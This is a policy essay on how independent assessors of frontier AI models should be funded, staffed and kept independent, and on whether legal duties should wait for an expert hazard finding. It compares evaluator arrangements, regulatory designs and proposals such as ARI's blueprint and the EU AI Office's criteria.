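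| Embedded evaluator | By agreement with the developer | The developer pays some; non-profits may use their own money | No common rule | Whatever the agreement allows | Varies, and the developer can redact |

The EU's panel most needs its own right to demand documents. A testing institute needs a budget that covers several years and a director with a fixed term, whom ministers can remove only for misconduct or incapacity. The institute should also have to publish its findings by a fixed date, with secret details removed, so that ministers can't suppress them. Publishing the NSA's findings would often defeat the purpose, but a second body with security clearance could repeat some of its tests.

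### The Gujarat experiment

The best-known experiment on how auditors are paid took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Auditors had to be certified and couldn't audit the same plant indefinitely, but each factory chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different system in a two-year experiment on 473 plants.

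About half the plants kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. In response, the plants cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

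Under the FRONTIER Act's top tier, the developer would choose and pay its verifier, just as firms chose and paid their auditors in the old Gujarat system. The Act would require verifiers to be licensed, but Gujarat's auditors were certified and still misreported. The experiment is a good reason to doubt that licensing would be enough.

The Gujarat experiment is weaker evidence that the same remedy would work for AI. A technician can find out whether an auditor lied by measuring the chimney again. But two honest AI evaluators can get very different results, as METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed, so there may be no correct answer to use in checking a verifier's work or setting its pay. The researchers also changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much random assignment contributed by itself. With five developers and a handful of verifiers, random assignment would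 also do less to keep verifiers independent, because each would soon have worked for most of the developers.

Central payment and repeat checks should transfer better. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would send developers' fees through a fund run by the regulator. It would also rotate verifiers, cap the share of a verifier's revenue that could come from one developer, and eventually have the government assign a second verifier in each area of risk. A marked difference between the two verifiers' results would prompt a review.

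The revenue limit shows how small the market is. Suppose five developers each hire one verifier at the same fee, and no verifier may get more than 25% of its revenue from any one developer. A verifier with no other business would need at least four of the five as clients, so there could be only one such verifier. ARI would adjust the limit to the size of the market, and separate contracts for each kind of risk would make room for more verifiers, but each would still have only five possible clients.

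### Should verifiers compete?

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments set the outcomes they want and require companies to buy regulation from competing, licensed private bodies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) suggests a voluntary version, in which developers that met a private body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. The government could authorise several bodies, which would compete on cost, standards and methods.

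The argument for competition among verifiers is that AI changes quickly. Ball expects a costly AI capability to become about ten times cheaper within a year, and he doubts that a single government regulator could adapt quickly enough. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification, praises the FRONTIER Act for the same reason. The bill sets one public standard, adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and leaves verifiers to improve their testing methods. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if its work was poor.

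Some of these advocates have a stake in the matter. Clark co-founded Anthropic, and Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote his paper. But their worry about slow regulators is reasonable, since Canada's species committee and the US Fish and Wildlife Service both fell years behind with much simpler subjects.

Developers may shop for a lenient verifier. Competition on cost and method can help everyone, but a verifier can also win clients by examining developers less closely. The legal protection Ball proposes would make this problem worse, because a certificate would be valuable even if the assessment behind it was poor, though he includes safeguards against a race to the bottom. ARI would give developers no immunity for passing an examination.

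The threat of losing a licence is also weak when failures are rare. Suppose a careful verifier's clients have a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year and a careless verifier's clients have a 2% chance. Over five years, the careful verifier has a 95% chance of a clean record, and the careless one has a 90% chance. The government would therefore learn very little from a clean record. To find the careless verifier, it would have to repeat the verifiers' work, which would require much of the expertise that licensing was supposed to let it do without.

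With so few developers, a verifier also can't afford to lose a client. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, questions whether the United States needs private assessors. The government uses private assessors for cloud-computing services because there are too many services for officials to check, but there are only about five leading AI developers. She argues that government assessors could start sooner and would be easier to keep independent. ARI thinks no healthy market of verifiers exists yet. It would have the government do every examination at first, then let private bodies check whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. The government would always decide whether those frameworks were good enough.

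Khan accepts that private help may become necessary as developers produce more models and use more of them internally. She also points out that a government institute would have to hire people from AI companies, because few others have the right experience. The objection about relying on former AI company staff therefore applies to every kind of assessor, and the remedies are much the same: waiting periods, and a rule that staff don't assess their former employers.

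Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't yet make standard safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. She wants the evidence to be public so that researchers can develop better standards. If she is right, the method that a licence would certify assessors to use doesn't exist yet.

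Competition might work better if verifiers sold their services to the regulator instead of to developers. Several firms could offer rival tests for the same hazard, and a public institute could buy the best ones and make the hazard finding itself. The firms would still have a reason to improve their methods, but no developer could reward them for leniency.

### The AI Office's criteria

The EU's AI Office wants to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal at a workshop on 15 July 2026, attended by experts from 19 organisations, and published a report in October. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* calls for evaluators who know the kind of harm they are testing for, have the skills to assess it, and are free of the developer's managerial, financial or operational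 influence. Workshop participants asked the office to clarify, among other things, how to score financial and managerial independence. The report gives the office's current views, which may change.

The scores would apply when a developer engages an outside evaluator under the EU's code of practice. They would not cover the scientific panel or the experts whom the Commission appoints for its own evaluations, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the July workshop. If the AI Office gave less weight to work from low-scoring evaluators, developers would have less reason to seek out lenient ones. Evaluators should have to reach a minimum score on each criterion, because with a single total, great technical skill could make up for a close business relationship with the developer.

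Whether developers should have to use an outside evaluator at all is a separate dispute. Frontier Model Forum (2025), a body that represents leading developers, supports third-party assessments "where appropriate". The think tank interface proposed that the code of practice require them by default, exempting only developers that had searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor. That rule would create demand for new evaluators, but developers would also need to show that they had searched in good faith.

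### Evaluators inside the developer

An embedded evaluator works for an outside organisation but has long-term access similar to an employee's. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to give independent evaluators this kind of access, and Sam Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic began by giving access to METR, an outside evaluator. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted content. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has less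 access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything itself because some information would help criminals or competitors.

Anthropic used its right to redact most of the key evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, the company said this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but still have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

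OpenAI's agreements of 16 November are narrower. thezvi reports that Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months, and that they can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR's first assessment covers a single large training run, less than METR had proposed. None of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, and thezvi concludes that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI calls the arrangement a first phase, so the company could still expand access.

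Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. Within weeks of the pledges, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, employees who fear dismissal will tell evaluators less. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, and a law could go further by protecting employees who give relevant information to an approved assessor.

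The AI Office plans a workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* raises the questions of what access evaluators should have, on what grounds a developer may redact a report, how disputes should be resolved, and whether individual evaluators should rotate. For now, each developer settles these questions in its own contracts. Embedded evaluators can still be the first outsiders to notice a dangerous capability, so the law should let them report it privately to the public assessor without the developer's consent.

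### A gate moves no faster than its assessors

If developers can't release a model until someone has assessed it, a shortage of assessors delays everyone. Suppose one team takes an average of two weeks to assess a model, so it can assess at most 26 a year. If models arrive at random and some take much longer to assess than others, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before an assessment starts.

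| Models submitted each year | Average wait with one team | Average wait with two teams |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 2 weeks | 1 day |
| 20 | 7 weeks | 2 days |
| 24 | 24 weeks | 4 days |

One team could in theory handle 24 models a year, but the average wait would be almost six months. A second team would cut the wait to four days, though each team would be idle more than half the time. An assessor that looks overstaffed in an ordinary month may therefore be about the right size. Staff could use the idle time to audit their tests or recheck older models.

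People who can do this work are scarce. Business Standard reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised. As start-up funding, the UK government gave £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, and Congress allowed the American institute, now CAISI, up to $10 million for the 2024 financial year. The draft Great American AI Act would give CAISI $100 million a year, a large increase, but Khan expects staff to remain the main constraint even then, because the institute would have to compete with AI companies' salaries. CAISI would also need classified computers for some of its tests.

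An assessment deadline works only if the law specifies what happens when the assessor misses it. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release but have no power to block them. Under this proposal, a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI didn't finish in time. Khan objects that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead. An extension is fairer to the public, but it makes developers wait because the government hired too few people. If developers paid a fee for each model they submitted, into a fund that only the assessor could spend, the assessor could add teams as the number of models grew.

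## Should duties wait for an independent finding?

Only some duties should wait for an independent finding. A developer can guard a large model against theft, test it and report accidents before anyone has judged how hazardous it is, and these precautions are a small burden if the model proves harmless. Restricting who can use a model is a much larger burden, and whether it is justified depends on what the model can do, so a government should normally have an independent finding first. A small but dangerous model is the difficult case, because a law based on size would not cover it and an expert body might never think to examine it.

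### The case for assessing first

Developers have an interest in low hazard ratings when higher ones bring legal duties. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the heads of technology companies to make fewer of the decisions about AI. The British parliamentary report *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026) warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when a company and public assessors disagree about safety.

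But some developers may want a high rating. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical when it could have defended a lower level. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, expects "significant prestige" for companies whose models qualify for his proposed top tier. Google DeepMind would be one of them. These examples weaken the claim that developers always rate their own models too low, but a company that gains from an exaggerated rating isn't a reliable judge either. Prestige would also matter less if the top tier kept a model off the market for months.

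A second reason for assessing first is that proxies misclassify models. Google made this argument in 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act. Its paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, objected to tiers based on compute, training data or user numbers. A small model can have dangerous abilities, and a model with few users can do great damage if those users make decisions in a critical industry. Google preferred performance tests, which it compared to crash tests for cars, but admitted that the field had no commonly established ones. It also wanted the tests to account for safety measures, so they would have measured risk rather than hazard.

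Independent assessments also misclassify models, and their findings arrive later than a compute figure. ARI therefore accepts compute as an imperfect starting point. Its blueprint covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The regulator would review the compute threshold regularly and eventually replace it with a definition based on capability. Until then, a dangerous model from a developer below the threshold would go unexamined.

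Publishing a finding also lets the public see when politicians refuse to act on it, as happened with Canada's marine fish. In the United States, it could also expose unjustified restrictions. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. ARI complains that his administration regularly uses unspecified criteria to block model releases. If experts published their findings first, voters could see whether the president had ignored a hazardous model or held back a harmless one.

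Some findings may be too sensitive to publish. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, whose authors include a former chief AI officer of the NSA, predicts that a testing body would soon produce findings that were themselves national security assets. Officials could still publish the hazard level and their response without describing the exploit or pathogen, though outsiders would have to take the level on trust. Publishing a finding also does not guarantee protection, since most of Canada's marine fish stayed off the list.

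Finally, a finding lets the government fit duties to the hazard. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, two groups of advisers to the European Commission recommend letting lower-risk uses of AI advance faster while requiring stronger testing where a deployment is high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. Releasing a model's weights, the learned values that let anyone run and alter it, is especially difficult to reverse. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* proposes tiers for such releases, based on risk assessment and demonstrated safety.

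Duties tied to a specific hazard protect people only if someone thought to test for it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei calls for mandatory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. ARI adds harmful manipulation, such as a foreign state's influence campaign. The government could therefore act against a model that was unusually good at running such campaigns under ARI's blueprint, but could not block it on that ground under Amodei's. General duties, such as reporting incidents, offer some protection against dangers missing from the list.

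### The case against waiting

If duties wait for a finding, the public is less protected in the meantime, and the length of tasks the best models can complete could double within four months. Hassabis proposes that developers voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release. Passing the review would be required for release in the United States only after the assessment method had proved effective. He expects this could happen quickly but sets no deadline, so a company that preferred voluntary review would benefit if doubts about the tests continued. Amodei wants a federal agency that could block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

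The law could delay the developer's work instead of delaying protection for the public. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the proposal would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to improve future ones. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait. Assessors could use the time to study the model, but only if they had access from the start. Otherwise the rule would delay harmless and hazardous models equally and leave officials no better informed.

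Another objection is that the science is immature. According to a Council on Foreign Relations piece, there is no settled science for assessing the most advanced models. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so early rules could have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. For that reason, Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws. Amodei now considers the risks clear enough for mandatory testing.

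Immature science is a reason for caution about making legal duties follow automatically from an assessment, but a weak reason to do without independent assessors. A developer rating its own model, or an official deciding whether to license its release, would use much the same tests. The Council on Foreign Relations paper itself says the open questions are no reason to delay creating a testing body. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) considered it premature to write thresholds into an Act of Parliament. It proposed leaving them to expert bodies and regulators, who could update them and so limit the damage from early mistakes.

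Hazard levels can also contain hidden value judgements. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a release only if a model imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. Both the figure of 50 and the word "imminently" involve political choices. Suppose one model has a 90% chance of killing 40 people and injuring nobody else (36 expected deaths), and another has a 1% chance of killing 10,000 (100 expected deaths). The first model would not meet the casualty threshold even if the harm were certain, and the second would meet it only if lawmakers count a 1% chance as an imminent risk.

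Lawmakers can answer this objection by defining the harms and acceptable probabilities themselves and asking experts only for estimates. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of such definitions among ten gaps in British policy. Having lawmakers define these terms would also help with public trust. The Council on Foreign Relations piece questions whether the public would trust a body that tested for what companies and security agencies fear but ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. A legislature could decide openly whether to include those harms.

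Some critics object that experts are not elected. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee insists that decisions about acceptable risk belong to the government, which answers to Parliament. The Tony Blair Institute opposed turning the UK's AI institute into a regulator because it might lose its standing as a trusted technical adviser. Both positions are compatible with requiring an independent assessment before duties apply, as long as an elected government or an agency answerable to it makes the designation.

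An independent finding can also restrain elected officials. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who would hold a kill switch over it (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)). If those officials needed an expert finding before they could block a model, they would find it harder to punish a company for political reasons. Amodei had proposed something like this in his earlier essay, where he called for a third-party assessment before the government blocks a model and for protections against political favouritism.

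Le Pogam also calls the regulator a single point of failure. If one body's biology test misses a dangerous ability, that ability will go undetected in every company's models, whereas developers using different tests might not all make the same mistake. A second body with its own tests would reduce this danger. Publishing the methods where that is safe would also reduce it, because an outsider who found a fault could help correct it for everyone. Amodei would accept several licensed evaluators in place of a government agency, though developers might then seek out a lenient one.

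A single body could also err in favour of the largest companies, which can afford the lawyers and staff to influence its rules. Axios reports that critics fear this kind of capture, and that start-ups would find certification much harder. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which would help most start-ups, but a small, dangerous model could be exempted too if the benchmarks failed to detect it.

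### No mandatory tiers, or a licence first

Some people reject any special duties for advanced models. Axios reports that the Trump administration has publicly resisted anything like "an FDA for AI" because it fears losing ground to China, although it has also intervened to restrict particular models. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside his own company. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) prefers to apply existing law to the uses of AI in each industry. He thinks it makes some practical sense to evaluate a model before a company uses it to build the next one, but asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that the model was safe enough.

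In its 2023 paper, Google likewise proposed that the law cover general-purpose AI only in high-risk uses, with developers assessing themselves and regulators able to check. Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory, now proposes a top tier and, eventually, a mandatory test before release, which is much more than the company accepted three years earlier.

Existing law works best when a known organisation uses AI for a known purpose. A health regulator can set rules for a hospital's diagnostic software, but it can't supervise a criminal who uses a general-purpose model to attack the hospital, and it usually has no authority over the company that trained the model. Opponents of tiered duties therefore need to show that ordinary criminal law, lawsuits and better computer security would control this kind of harm.

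Others want companies to get permission first. ControlAI, a campaign group, would require a licence to train a model using more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP (*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*). Applicants would need detailed plans for reducing risks, including ways to shut the system down. Data centres capable of more than 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second would also need a licence. At that speed, a data centre would take more than three years to perform 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, so the rule would cover facilities much too small to train the largest models.

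A regulator can't test a model before its developer has trained it, so the decision on a training licence has to rest on planned compute and promised safeguards. This brings back the weaknesses of a proxy. ControlAI partly compensates with prohibitions that apply to models of any size, including one on AI systems improving other AI systems. Lorica asks whether a ban on AI self-improvement would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline. If it would, the prohibition could make much of the leading developers' ordinary work illegal.

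A regulator can decide whether to permit a model's release by testing the finished model. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of modern AI, wants an international authority inspired by drug control, according to Libnanews' *AI*. Companies would have to supply evidence of a model's expected benefits and possible harms before putting it on the market. Developers would lose money while the authority was deciding, so they would have a reason to supply good evidence quickly. But a slow or understaffed authority would delay every model, including the harmless ones.

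Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders go further, proposing a permanent ban on AI too powerful for humans to control (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*). Amodei rejects a halt because he thinks authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and the world would lose great benefits. Even a ban would require assessment, because somebody would have to judge which systems were too powerful to control.

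### Four designs, two models

Suppose a large company uses 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train a translation model with no dangerous abilities. A start-up uses 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train a biology model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen. Both companies release their models on the same day, and people use them for a year. An expert body and the responsible officials need three months after opening a case to make a legal designation. Unless the start-up reports the danger, nobody notices it until a university researcher tests the model four months after release.

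| Design | Large, harmless model | Small, dangerous model | Who bears the cost of delay | Who gathers evidence | If the expert body never acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty until a finding | No duties | 7 months without the duties it needs | The public | The expert body | Neither developer owes anything |
| Duties by proxy, with later correction | 3 months of needless duties | 7 months without the duties it needs | The large company, and the public for small models | The large company, to leave the tier; the expert body, for small models | The large model stays in the tier and the small one stays out |
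| Self-classification, with audit and penalties | No duties | No gap if the start-up rates it correctly; otherwise 7 months | The public, though the start-up may pay a penalty later | Each developer, then the body's auditors | Each developer's own rating stands |
| Basic duties for all, extra duties on a finding | Basic duties only | 3 months without the extra duties, or 7 if the start-up's test misses the danger | Every developer pays a little, and the public waits for the extra duties | Each developer runs standard tests, and the expert body follows up | The basic duties continue, but the extra ones never start |

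Under the first design, the expert body would probably examine the translation model before the biology model, because the translation model is larger and better known. A default listing rule like Canada's would not help, because the experts would not have made a finding.

The second design resembles the EU's. The large company has good reason to prove that its model is harmless, while the start-up has no reason to draw attention to itself. Three months of unnecessary duties do little damage unless the duties prohibit release.

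Self-classification works well when the start-up is honest and competent. If the start-up is dishonest, it depends on the penalties. Suppose the proper duties would cost the start-up $2 million, the regulator audits 10% of developers, and an audit detects a false rating half the time. The start-up then has a 5% chance of getting caught, so the fine must exceed $40 million to make cheating unprofitable. A start-up might go bankrupt before paying that much, and the Tony Blair Institute doubted that fines do much to change companies' behaviour. A fine also wouldn't help a start-up that didn't know how to test for biological hazards.

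Audits can also miss a well-written but misleading report. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports independent audits of developers' risk reports but doesn't know how a law could specify a report that a determined company couldn't easily game. This problem affects the fourth design too, because the start-up runs the first test. The expert body could reduce the problem by supplying the test and repeating it on a random sample of models.

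Whether the fourth design is worthwhile depends on how burdensome the basic duties are. Suppose a month of needless upper-tier duties counts as one unit of harm and a month without necessary duties counts as nine. Compared with the first design, the standard test brings the biology model to the expert body's attention four months sooner, which avoids 36 units. If the basic duties are a tenth as burdensome as the upper tier, each developer bears 1.2 units a year, and the scheme breaks even if it catches one such model for every 30 it covers. If they are a hundredth as burdensome, one in 300 is enough. These figures are invented, but they show why "basic duties for all" has to mean a short automated test and simple reporting rules, perhaps with an exemption for very small models.

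Several of the American proposals would not cover the biology model. It is below ARI's compute threshold, and the start-up probably hasn't spent $100 million on training. Amodei's mandatory testing would also start at a compute threshold, although he gives no figure. Hassabis's plan could cover the model if the top tier's benchmarks measured biological hazards, but not if they measured only general ability. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission could designate the model, provided somebody brought it to the Commission's attention.

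An expert finding can also fail because officials don't act on it. Under Anthropic's draft bill, Truthout reports, only the Department of Commerce could ask a court to halt a model. ARI would let senior officials issue an emergency order that took effect immediately but lapsed after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Such an order would suit the biology model better. If the model failed the standard test, officials could stop its release at once, and the start-up wouldn't have to wait for the full assessment before a judge looked at the evidence.
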